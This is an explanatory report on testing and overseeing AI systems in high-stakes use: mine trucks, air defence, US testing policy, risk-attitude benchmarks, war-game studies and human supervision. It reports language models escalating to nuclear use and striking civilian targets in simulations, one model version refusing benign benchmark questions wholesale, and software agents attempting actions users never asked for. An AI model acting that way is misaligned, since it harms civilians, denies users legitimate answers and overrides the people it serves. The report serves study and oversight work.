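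Testers can also search for failures deliberately. In fuzz testing, they feed the system random and unexpected inputs, and in boundary testing, they try conditions at the edges of its operating envelope, the stated conditions in which it is approved to work. This finds failures far faster than random trials, but because the testers picked the hard cases, they have to weight each case by how often it occurs to get a failure rate. If a truck fails in 5 of 1,000 trials at a foggy junction, and fog affects 1% of crossings, fog adds about 1 failure in 20,000 crossings. The estimate depends on the accuracy of the 1% figure, and it leaves out any hard case that nobody thought to try. The weights also mean little against an enemy who can choose the conditions.

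*Bayesian updating* combines trials with a starting belief, so that other evidence can reduce the number of trials. Suppose an assessor reviews the battery's design and gives a 90% probability that it misidentifies 1 friendly aircraft in 100,000, and a 10% probability that a flaw raises this to 1 in 1,000. After n clean trials, the probability of the flaw is

0.1 × 0.999ⁿ / (0.1 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.9 × 0.99999ⁿ).

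After 5,000 clean trials, the probability of the flaw is less than 0.1%. The rule of three would require six times as many trials to support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, but this result depends on the assessor having considered the right flaws. If the flaw would cause only one failure in 10,000 trials, the same 5,000 trials lower its probability only from 10% to 6.6%. A cautious assessor therefore gives subtle flaws substantial weight at the start and checks how much the result changes under other starting beliefs, because a confident starting belief can easily influence the result more than the trials do.

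### What US military guidance requires

In the US military, manuals set requirements for programmes and guidebooks explain how to meet them, according to a webinar by CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre. The main manual for AI is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing, or testing whether a system works in realistic use.

The manual's best safeguard is an *independent test dataset*, which testers must keep from the developers. It must share no examples with the training data, represent real operations, allow for erroneous inputs and include cases unlike those in training. It should also grow over time. Without such a dataset, developers can tune a system to its test, even unintentionally, and its score is then of little use for predicting how it will perform in new situations. Testers must also try to deceive the system and corrupt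 its data, which partly addresses the problem of adaptive enemies.

Several of the manual's rules apply after the system enters service. The programme manager must set criteria that trigger new tests. Test teams must support ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. They must also help detect *data drift*, a gradual change in the inputs. For the battery, drift might mean that more of its radar tracks come from small drones than in the tests.

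The Department of Defense manual does not set a minimum number of trials or a confidence level, so two programmes could follow it and produce very different evidence. It also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. It therefore does not cover a language model that advises a commander, which needs its own behavioural tests.

Two guidebooks cover developmental testing, the testing done while engineers are still building the system. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. A small change in the input can change the output, and frequent updates make it hard to generalise from any one test. The guidebook recommends involving testers from the start of development and adding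 mathematical proofs where possible. It leaves generative AI to later releases.

The Department of Defense's September guidebook on autonomous systems advises testers to combine several kinds of evidence, since no single method is sufficient. It recommends testing single components first, such as the battery's target classifier, then groups of components, and finally the whole system in realistic exercises. The results become evidence in an assurance argument, which is much like a safety case. The Department presents this as advice and does not claim that following it guarantees success.

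### Changes in 2026

The manual and the two guidebooks appear to be the latest detailed US guidance on testing these systems, but Pentagon policy has shifted towards speed. A January 2026 strategy memo from the Pentagon, now called the Department of War (2026), lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate. It creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law, which presumably includes much of the manual. The memo also orders a process for deploying the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release.

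In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) object that the deadline defeats its own purpose, because operators will bypass a model if nobody has worked out how it fails. They also think generative models change too often for the old approach of testing once and deploying indefinitely. The memo argues that moving too slowly is the greater risk, and that operators can provide feedback within days. Field use does produce evidence that no test range can. But feedback gives a failure rate only if someone also counts the uses without a failure, and the harm can be large if the whole force gets the model on the same day.

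DOT&E, the office that checks such evidence, has also shrunk. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit for Congress, shows that it had 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 a month later and 45 in January 2026. The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173. In February 2026, its oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track purchasing route, according to Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight, watchdog*. By the end of July, DOT&E had also taken its unclassified annual reports off its website, according to a letter of complaint published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). The Pentagon cited operational security, and the reports were still reachable by direct link in mid-August, according to the watchdog group POGO.

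GAO reports that Pentagon officials plan to revise the general policies on weapons testing by the end of 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave defence and intelligence agencies 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods for testing AI. The memorandum requires publication only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never see the methods.

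### Using limited deployment to gather evidence

An organisation that cannot test enough beforehand can begin with a few systems in easy conditions and add more as the operating record grows. Each stage needs a cap on exposure, a rule for expanding and a trigger for stopping. Managers should write these down before the stage begins, because they will be strongly tempted to move the target if a result narrowly misses it.

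The safest first stage is *shadow mode*, in which the software makes decisions but nothing acts on them. The battery could track ordinary air traffic in peacetime and record what it would have fired at. If 1,000 aircraft pass each day, it would log 30,000 encounters in a month, which would take six years on the test range. But many of these encounters would be with the same airliners on the same routes, broadcasting their identity to an unjammed radar. The record would be good evidence that the battery is safe near a civilian airport in peacetime, but much weaker evidence that it would be safe in a war.

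### One stage at the mine

Suppose the mine is still replacing its human drivers and first runs 10 driverless trucks for 100 days. Each truck makes 30 trips a day and crosses the junction once per trip, which gives 30,000 crossings in total. Collisions should be too rare to count, so the mine counts near misses, defined as a driverless truck entering the junction while another vehicle is in it or is within 210 metres of it and moving towards it.

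The mine will expand to 30 trucks if the 95% upper bound on near misses is below 1 in 5,000 trips. Its rules follow from that target:

- After no near misses or one, the mine expands. With one, the bound is about 1 in 6,300.
- After two, the bound is about 1 in 4,800, which is slightly too high. The stage runs for five more days, and the mine expands if they are clean.
- A third near miss, or any collision, stops the driverless trucks until engineers have found the cause.

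The next table shows how well these rules distinguish good software from bad, leaving out the rule about collisions.

| True rate of near misses | Expected in 30,000 trips | Expands on time | Runs five more days | Stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3 | 96% | 3% | Under 1% |
| 1 in 30,000 | 1 | 74% | 18% | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 | 20% | 22% | 58% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 6 | 2% | 4% | 94% |

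Software that only just misses the target has about a 5% chance of passing, including the extra days. The rule also often stops adequate software. If software fails 1 time in 10,000, half the rate allowed, the trucks stop more often than not. A mine can improve these odds by running a longer stage, but it should not loosen the rule partway through.

The cap also limits the harm from bad software. Suppose one near miss in 50 ends in a collision. If the mine put all 100 trucks on the road at once and the near-miss rate were 1 in 5,000, it would have about 220 near misses and four collisions a year. In the staged rollout, the trucks stop after three near misses at most, so the chance of a collision is no more than about 6%.

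The stage reveals very little about shared faults. In the earlier example, a fault in every truck had a 0.0001 chance of striking on any given day, so 100 days have only a 1% chance of revealing it, although running just ten trucks does limit the worst day to ten harms. To test for such a fault, engineers have to create the suspected triggers themselves, for example by giving trucks on a test track a faulty map or cutting the power to their radio network.

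The result also applies only to the conditions of those 100 days. If they fell in the dry season, the result provides no evidence about wet ramps. Expansion also changes the conditions, because 30 driverless trucks make the junction busier than 10 did. The mine can therefore give the first stage's results some weight when it estimates the failure rate for the second, but it shouldn't simply add the trips from both stages together.

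### Counting incidents and near misses

Incident counts are misleading unless they are compared with exposure, such as the number of trips. If the mine has two near misses in 10,000 trips in June and three in 40,000 trips in July, the count has risen by half but the rate has fallen by more than 60%. A manager who sees only the count might stop a fleet that is improving, or praise one that had fewer incidents only because it made fewer trips.

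Near misses provide information sooner than collisions, but they predict collisions only if the two have similar causes. A mine could eliminate hundreds of harmless late stops without preventing the rare failure that kills someone. So the assumption that one near miss in 50 becomes a collision needs checking against experience at this and other mines.

Missing reports are a harder problem. People may stop reporting near misses if a report leads to blame or paperwork, and the drop in reports will look like an improvement in safety. Automatic logs help, but a truck cannot log a near miss with a pickup it never detected, so the mine needs a second source, such as a camera at the junction or position records from the pickups.

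Monitoring the inputs can give a warning before anything goes wrong. If the scanners record more dust than they did in any test, the mine can slow the trucks without waiting for three near misses.

### Approving the system again after an update

After an update, the mine can keep any part of its record that it has a reason to think still applies. The record on braking probably still applies after a change to the colour scheme on the controller's map, but not after the network that detects vehicles is retrained, even if the training data barely changed. The Department of Defense manual notes that training on the same data more than once can produce different models.

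Comparing software versions by replaying recorded trips takes little work. Suppose the mine runs 300,000 recorded crossings through the old software and the new, and the two disagree on 40. Engineers only have to examine those 40 by hand. If the new decision is safe in every one, the rule of three puts the rate of newly introduced failures below 1 in 100,000 for crossings like the recorded ones. Replay is limited, however, because the recorded pickup driver was reacting to the old software and might have done something else if the truck had braked a second earlier.

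The new version should therefore start on a few trucks, with its own cap and stopping trigger, while the rest keep running the old version. If the new version performs badly, the mine can restore the old one. If the mine updates ten trucks at a time, a faulty update like CrowdStrike's would stop only those ten.

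## Measuring how language models decide in high-stakes scenarios

Engineers can count failures when everyone agrees on what a failure is. For example, a truck that enters an occupied junction has failed, whoever owns it. But an organisation might also ask a language model whether to shut down a plant over a doubtful reading, or whether to respond to an attack immediately. Two competent managers can agree on all the facts of such a case and still choose differently because one is more willing to take risks. A model can therefore assess the facts accurately and still take more or less risk than the organisation wants, and detecting this requires a different kind of test from counting failures.

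### Risk attitude

In *Alignment of AI Systems' Risk Attitudes, and Four Real-Life Examples*, Paté-Cornell (2025) separates information, which is right or wrong, from decisions, which also depend on preferences. In one example, an AI system recommended a surgical test after a patient's scan was slightly unclear. The patient declined because she was less cautious than the system and knew more about her medical history. Paté-Cornell holds that no risk attitude is "right" in general, and that the system's attitude should match the decision maker's.

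Suppose a process plant gets a doubtful reading from a pump (the figures are invented). Shutting down to inspect the pump costs $2 million for certain. Running until the next planned maintenance has a 10% chance of wrecking $15 million of equipment, though nobody would be hurt. The average loss from continuing to run is $1.5 million, so a company that cares only about averages keeps the plant running.

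A company with only $20 million might reasonably refuse, since the bad outcome would take three-quarters of what it has. Economists describe such an attitude with a *utility function* U, which gives the value of each level of wealth to its owner. A common choice is the logarithm, under which every halving of wealth is equally bad. In millions of dollars, the small company compares

shutting down: ln 18 ≈ 2.890

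running on: 0.9 × ln 20 + 0.1 × ln 5 ≈ 2.857

and shuts down. With $1 billion, the same formula would tell it to run on. Paté-Cornell measures risk aversion as −U″/U′, the curvature of the function relative to its slope. For the logarithm this is 1 divided by wealth, so the small company is 50 times as risk averse as the large one.

The large company would pay up to about $1.5 million for the shutdown, and the small one up to about $2.6 million. Their attitudes to risk change the decision only when the cost falls between those figures. Below that range both shut down, and above it both keep running. If the shutdown costs $2 million, an adviser that correctly estimates the 10% and recommends running on is right for the large company and wrong for the small one.

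Paté-Cornell assumes that analysts have written a utility function into the system and can therefore read and adjust it. Developers don't write one into a language model. Its attitude toward risk comes from training, and testers have to infer it from the model's choices.

### The November 2026 benchmark

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's caution by finding the point at which it switches from a gamble to a sure amount. In the basic question, the gamble pays 20 tokens half the time and nothing otherwise. The sure amount ranges from 5 to 15 tokens, and the model gets each offer 50 times. The sure amount that the model treats as equal to the gamble is its *certainty equivalent*. The gamble pays 10 tokens on average, and a model that chooses by the average has a certainty equivalent of about 9.5, because it switches between 9 and 10.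 A lower certainty equivalent means more caution.

They tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and four Chinese developers in 21 conditions. Eight conditions used tokens and varied who received them and what the tokens could be used for. The other 13 were short stories with realistic details, on subjects such as medicine, farming, a pension fund and the AI's own computing power.

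In the plainest token conditions, where the tokens bought nothing, some models were more cautious on behalf of a person than for themselves.

| Model | Tokens for itself | Tokens for a person | Tokens for another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
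| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |

Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-8B stayed within 0.15 tokens of 9.5 whoever benefited.

In the 13 stories, most models stayed close to the average, but Opus 5 was strongly cautious in six. In one run of the pension story, it chose a guaranteed return of 6% a year over an even chance of 12% or 2%, which averages 7%, and explained that retired teachers could not absorb a shortfall. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also strongly cautious about the pension fund. In another story, the model chose how many of every 100 decisions it could make without human review. Opus 5 took a guaranteed 14 over an even chance of 80 or 10, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash gambled even when the guaranteed number was 34. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that the models' explanations may not be the real causes of their choices.

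The models also became more cautious as the stakes grew. In a separate test, the gamble paid either half or one and a half times its average, and the average rose from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol valued the gamble at its average when that was $10, but would give up about 8% of the average for certainty at $10 million. The share given up rose from about 5% to 15% for Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from 10% to 24% for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 would therefore accept about $7.6 million in place of a gamble worth $10 million on average. A company that tries out an AI adviser on small purchases will learn little about how it would handle a large one.

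All these gambles had even odds, but the typical choice in safety work involves a small chance of disaster. This is a serious gap because people weigh small probabilities differently from large ones, and models may too. Mikaelson and colleagues list the even odds as a limitation, and add that choices between lotteries may not predict what a model does when it acts as an agent.

### Changes in wording and changes in version

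To test the effect of wording, Mikaelson and colleagues rephrased the token question in 37 ways without changing its content. In 31 more versions, they added a detail that should make no difference, such as a financial adviser who will review the answer. The answers from GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.6 barely changed. Opus 5's certainty equivalent varied by about 0.9 tokens in each set, even after excluding the most extreme fifth of the versions. Changing the order of the two options shifted it by 0.95, and showing the offers one at a time instead of all together shifted it by 1.46. Because higher numbers here mean more variation, Opus 5 was the least stable of the four models, although the paper describes it as "more stable" than the others.

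The other three may be steady because they do the same calculation every time. Older models usually calculated the average correctly too, but they more often chose against it because of the story. Among answers that followed the average, the share that never engaged with the story rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. Ignoring the story makes a model easier to predict, but it can also make the model predictably wrong for a particular user. Such a model would presumably tell the small company to keep the pump running unless someone explained the company's finances.

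Stating the consequences of a bad result may make a model's decisions less sensitive to wording. When the wording changed, cautious answers moved by only 0.01 to 0.06 on the benchmark's normalised scale in three stories where a bad result automatically triggered a fixed consequence, such as closing a bridge. They moved by 0.15 to 0.24 in three stories where the model had to judge for itself how much a bad result mattered. Six stories are too few to rely on, but an organisation can easily try this with its own limits.

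A new version can change a model's behaviour much more than rewording the questions does. Opus 5 answered all 17,750 questions. Its successor, Opus 5.5, refused every question about tokens for itself and 69% of those about tokens for a person, so Mikaelson and colleagues had to leave it out of the comparison. Opus 5.5 refused the story about human review 89% of the time when the gamble was listed first, but only 1% of the time when the sure option was. A safety filter produced the refusals without explanation. Testers should count refusals as results, because a model that gives no answer in an emergency has also failed.

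### Targeting choices in simulated wars

Military researchers more often use war games, in which models choose actions over several turns. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), models ran invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national-security experts in a two-move game about a crisis between the United States and China. Models and experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. Where they differed, the models could be more aggressive, depending on the model and on whether it acted out a discussion among the players or only stated their moves. The models also failed to reflect differences in the players' backgrounds.

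In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) adapted the code by Rivera and colleagues to study which targets models choose. Each game had six anonymous countries, all run by the same model, and lasted 14 turns. On each turn, a country could take three actions from a list of 30. Fifteen of these were strikes: five on military targets, five on dual-use ones such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian ones such as hospitals and refugee camps. The law of war forbids attacks directed at civilian sites, so Drinkall counted any such strike as a breach. Attacks on dual-use sites can be lawful.

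Each of the three models played 30 games.

| Model | Games with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per game | Dual-use strikes per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The difference in civilian strikes between Llama and Gemini is statistically significant, but GPT-4o's number could plausibly match either model's. Civilian strikes varied little whether the war was set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

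In each game, six countries take three actions on each of 14 turns, which makes 252 choices. Llama's civilian strikes were only about 1.4% of the possible total, but most of its games included at least one.

Drinkall also estimated the civilian casualties from each dual-use or civilian strike by averaging the casualties from three real attacks of the same kind, which gave 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital. The average estimate per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test with only one question per model would have missed this increase.

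Drinkall admits that half of the actions on the list were strikes, which may have encouraged the models to choose them. The study also had no human players for comparison. This lack of comparison matters less for strikes on civilians than for strikes on dual-use targets, because the law sets the standard for attacks on civilians regardless of what human players would have done.

### Simulated nuclear crises

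In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. On each turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and the side that escalated further gained territory.

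At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the 21 games, and at least one threatened a strategic attack (on the opponent's homeland) in 76%. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose any of the eight concessions on the list.

The 95% figure is a share of games, and the 329 turns work out to about 31 choices per game. If each choice independently had a 10% chance of being a nuclear strike, 96% of such games would contain at least one. The result is alarming for a system that would make a long series of decisions, but it does not mean that the models recommended a nuclear strike in 95% of their choices.

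A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticises the game's random accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps higher, and it never substituted a lower one. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it in one, but in the other two GPT-5.2 chose a lower step and an accident raised it to all-out war. The post also points out that the rules rewarded aggression. These are good reasons to give less weight to the number of all-out wars. But accidents do not explain why the models never made a concession, and one of GPT-5.2's two choices was already an expanded nuclear campaign.

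Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Against other models, it lost all four open-ended games and won six of the eight with a deadline. There were few games, and the deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the two effects. Still, a tester who had seen only the open-ended games would have thought the model much more restrained than it was.

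*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used single multiple-choice questions instead. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Eight models answered every version of each scenario five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. The rate of either using or threatening to use them ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM.

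GPT-5.2 took part in both studies and used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games. Much of the contrast between the studies probably comes from the set-up, because Payne's players made many choices in a row, had more nuclear options and gained territory by escalating.

The models' answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often. The models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, a gap that may partly reflect real differences in doctrine. Adding sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear choices by 4 to 8 percentage points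 for three models and had no clear effect on the other five.

### From simulated crises to real advice

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between language models provide data about the models but little evidence of how human leaders would behave in a crisis. They suspect that models escalate because published work on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and seldom about how to accept defeat. Their argument is a strong objection to replacing human players with models, but a much weaker one to testing a model that will advise a commander, because the tester then wants to know how the model itself behaves.

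The artificial scenarios are a more damaging problem for that purpose. Payne's instructions described one leader as unpredictable, with a high tolerance for risk, so a model may have been acting the part. Payne replies that each model played both sides and that the models behaved very differently under identical instructions. That is good evidence that the models differ, but not of how any of them would behave with an ordinary staff officer's instructions. Fixed lists of actions also distort the results. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 19% of the escalation answers and 39% of the others, usually to combine options or attach conditions.

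The models also go out of date quickly. According to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), the 2024 Stanford simulations used early versions of ChatGPT and Claude, along with Meta's Llama 2. Those results are not a sound basis for choosing a model today. Payne and Jensen and colleagues have published their materials, so others can run the same tests on newer models.

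Human baselines are the weakest part of this research. Of the military studies here, only the one by Lamparth and colleagues directly compared models with experts. Jensen and colleagues left experts out partly because experts can disagree sharply, so a fair comparison would need a wide range of them. Without a baseline, a researcher can say that one model is more aggressive than another, but not that either is too aggressive. An organisation can partly solve this by having its own managers or officers answer the questions first.

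### Using the results

Published results can help a risk manager rule out a model or decide what to test, but they are a poor basis for the final choice. Jensen and colleagues found that a model's behaviour in one area often did not carry over to another. Claude, for example, was among the least forceful models in escalation but declined arms-control agreements more often than five of the other seven. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each finished system separately, because its instructions, documents and tools may change how the model behaves.

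The small company with the doubtful pump could adapt the certainty-equivalent method to its decision by raising the price of the shutdown from $1 million to $3 million in small steps and recording the price at which each model stops recommending it. A model that switches near $1.5 million accepts too much risk for this company, while one that switches near $2.6 million is suitable. The company should also vary the odds, including one-in-1,000 disasters, and repeat the questions with different wording and with a deadline. Five runs are not enough, because by the rule of three it takes about 60 independent runs without a dangerous recommendation to show that the rate is below 5%.

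The test also suggests where to set limits. Between $1.5 million and $2.6 million, the answer depends on risk attitude, so the company could send those cases to a manager and let the model advise on the rest. Or it could use the model only to estimate the probability of damage and calculate the choice with its own utility function, which managers can read and change. The second method is better where the losses are easy to put in dollars. Consulting a second model would add little if both follow the average, since they would make the same mistake for this company.

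A military planning tool should have a rule that removes civilian targets from its options, even if it rarely strikes civilians in simulation. Because the harm in Drinkall's games grew over time, officers could also review the whole plan every few turns instead of approving one step after another.

The company should repeat its test after every update, including changes to the model's instructions. Suppose a new version estimated the chance of damage just as well but stopped choosing inspections once they cost $1.5 million, instead of $2.6 million. Its accuracy scores would stay the same, but the plant would start running through warnings when its managers would have paid $2 million for an inspection.

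## Human supervision as a safeguard

Organisations often deal with an AI system's remaining errors by having a person approve its recommendations. Safety engineers treat that person as a barrier, like a relief valve or an emergency brake, and every barrier sometimes fails. The number of errors that get through is the number the AI makes multiplied by the share the person misses.

Suppose an AI system sends the mine's controller 500 recommendations a day, such as reopening a closed road, and 10 of them (2%) are wrong. A controller who catches 80% of the errors lets 2 through. If the mine expands and the system sends 1,000 recommendations a day at the same error rate, 20 are wrong. If the controller now catches only 50% of them, 10 get through, five times as many as before. The extra volume alone would have raised the number from 2 to 4. The rest of the increase comes from poorer checking,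 because the time for each recommendation in an eight-hour shift has fallen from nearly a minute to under 30 seconds.

Besides time and workload, the share of errors a supervisor catches depends on what information they have and whether they are under pressure to approve. A controller who sees only the software's own map won't notice that the map is out of date. If the production manager complains about every refusal, the controller will probably refuse less often.

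The average also doesn't show which errors the controller catches. Suppose 8 of the 10 daily errors are obvious and the controller catches 95% of those, while the other 2 are subtle and the controller catches 20%. That still comes to 80% overall. If the developers then fix all the obvious errors, the AI makes a fifth as many errors, but the number the controller misses falls only from 2 a day to 1.6.

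### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. A Patriot battery can operate in semi-automatic mode, in which a crew member must approve each launch, or in automatic mode, in which it fires unless someone stops it.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado, which was descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, the battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the inquiry thought they should have been limited to the known threat from Iraq.

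The battery crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming at them. They sent a "friend or foe" query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that its pilot and navigator did not know about. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

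They also had little information from outside. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was isolated, not that it fired by itself. According to Scharre, it was in semi-automatic mode, and a person approved the launch.

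That approval was a weak safeguard because the crew's check was not independent of the computer's. The computer had already counted the missing reply as a sign of a hostile missile, and the crew's query repeated the same test, which the broken transponder had made unreliable.

The inquiry also found that the Army had trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system" and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

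After the Tornado shootdown, commanders kept Patriot batteries in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that someone would check again before anything fired. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who studied the shootdowns for the Army, describes in *Patriot Wars* how this safeguard failed on 2 April. Radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But in automatic mode, a ready launcher fires at any threat on the screen, and one did. The missile's seeker found no ballistic missile, and it apparently turned to a nearby US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

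The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's version, which differs from Hawley's. Two batteries each mistook the aircraft itself for a missile, their matching reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered two launches. The accounts differ on whether anyone meant to fire. Hawley's is more convincing on the mechanism, since the official summary does not explain why the operators were fooled. The second safeguard added no protection in either account. In Hawley's, it was a standby setting whose effect the officer had misunderstood or forgotten, and in Central Command's, it was a second battery that made the same mistake as the first.

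### What the inquiries found about trust

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the Patriot missile defense system's operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators were trained to trust the software. This would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights.

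Because there were so few real missiles, even a tiny error rate made many of the alarms false. Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about 1 in 20,000, but they fired at only 11 targets, so 18% of their engagements were against friendly aircraft. A crew could have known that the system was right about more than 99.99% of aircraft and still have had good reason to doubt the targets it presented.

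Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, traces the problem to decisions made years before the war. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the training did not include this finding. The Army's own inquiry criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley puts much of the responsibility on the developers, trainers and commanders who had taught the crews to rely on the machine.

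The Army has since taught crews to question the system's classifications. But in 2010, DOT&E found that Patriot's complexity exceeded its operators' capabilities and training. In 2017, Hawley wrote that training had not become much longer, and that similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

### C-RAM and a more specific check

After the Patriot shootdowns, the United States developed C-RAM, which defends bases against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Its radars find and track incoming rounds, and its software automatically marks a no-fire zone around each friendly aircraft. A person then verifies that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way before pressing the button that lets the weapon fire.

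Scharre considers this close to the best arrangement because the software safeguard tracks aircraft more precisely than a person could, and the human safeguard can react to something the designers did not foresee. The operator's task is also more specific than that of the Patriot crew, who mainly had to decide whether to accept the computer's label.

The evidence for C-RAM is thin, though, because Scharre relies on one operator's description of the job and has no figures for errors caught or missed. The operator's check is also less independent if it uses the same information as the software. If the screen showed only the output of the same radars, a false track could deceive both the software and the operator. Some attacks are too fast for a person to check, so at least 30 countries have similar defences with a mode that does not wait for approval.

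### Experiments on people who supervise AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) report the largest experiment on automation bias in military decisions in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had to identify aircraft, with advice from a human or an AI system. Horowitz and Kahn varied how thoroughly the adviser was said to have been tested and trained, to see when people would rely on it.

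The study's results supported the hypothesis that people with a little knowledge of AI trust it most. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with somewhat more relied on it too much, and this effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Task difficulty, general trust in AI and how competent the adviser was said to be also affected people's choices.

This result is a reason for caution about short introductory courses, which might turn sceptics into people who trust the machine too much. It does not prove this, because Horowitz and Kahn measured people's knowledge and did not assign them to training. Their participants were also members of the public answering a survey. Horowitz and Kahn argue that this matters little for identifying aircraft, which fairly junior soldiers do, but the participants did not believe they faced an imminent missile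 strike.

Experiments with software agents come closer to measuring the share of errors a supervisor catches. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, and a second group had an AI model review the actions. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

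People who set rules in advance blocked the least overreach, 20 percentage points less than people who judged every action and 14.5 points less than the AI reviewer. This was mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the agent acted. A person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but this did not lead to better decisions.

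Yan's counts imply that the rule-setters blocked about 40% of the overreach, the AI reviewer about 54% and the people who judged every action about 60%. The last two are too close to rank with groups this small. Even the people who judged every action let through about two in five cases of overreach, with only 18 decisions to make. Some participants may have noticed that an action went beyond the request and approved it anyway because it seemed useful. Participants had no real money or files at stake, so people might be more careful in practice, at least at first.

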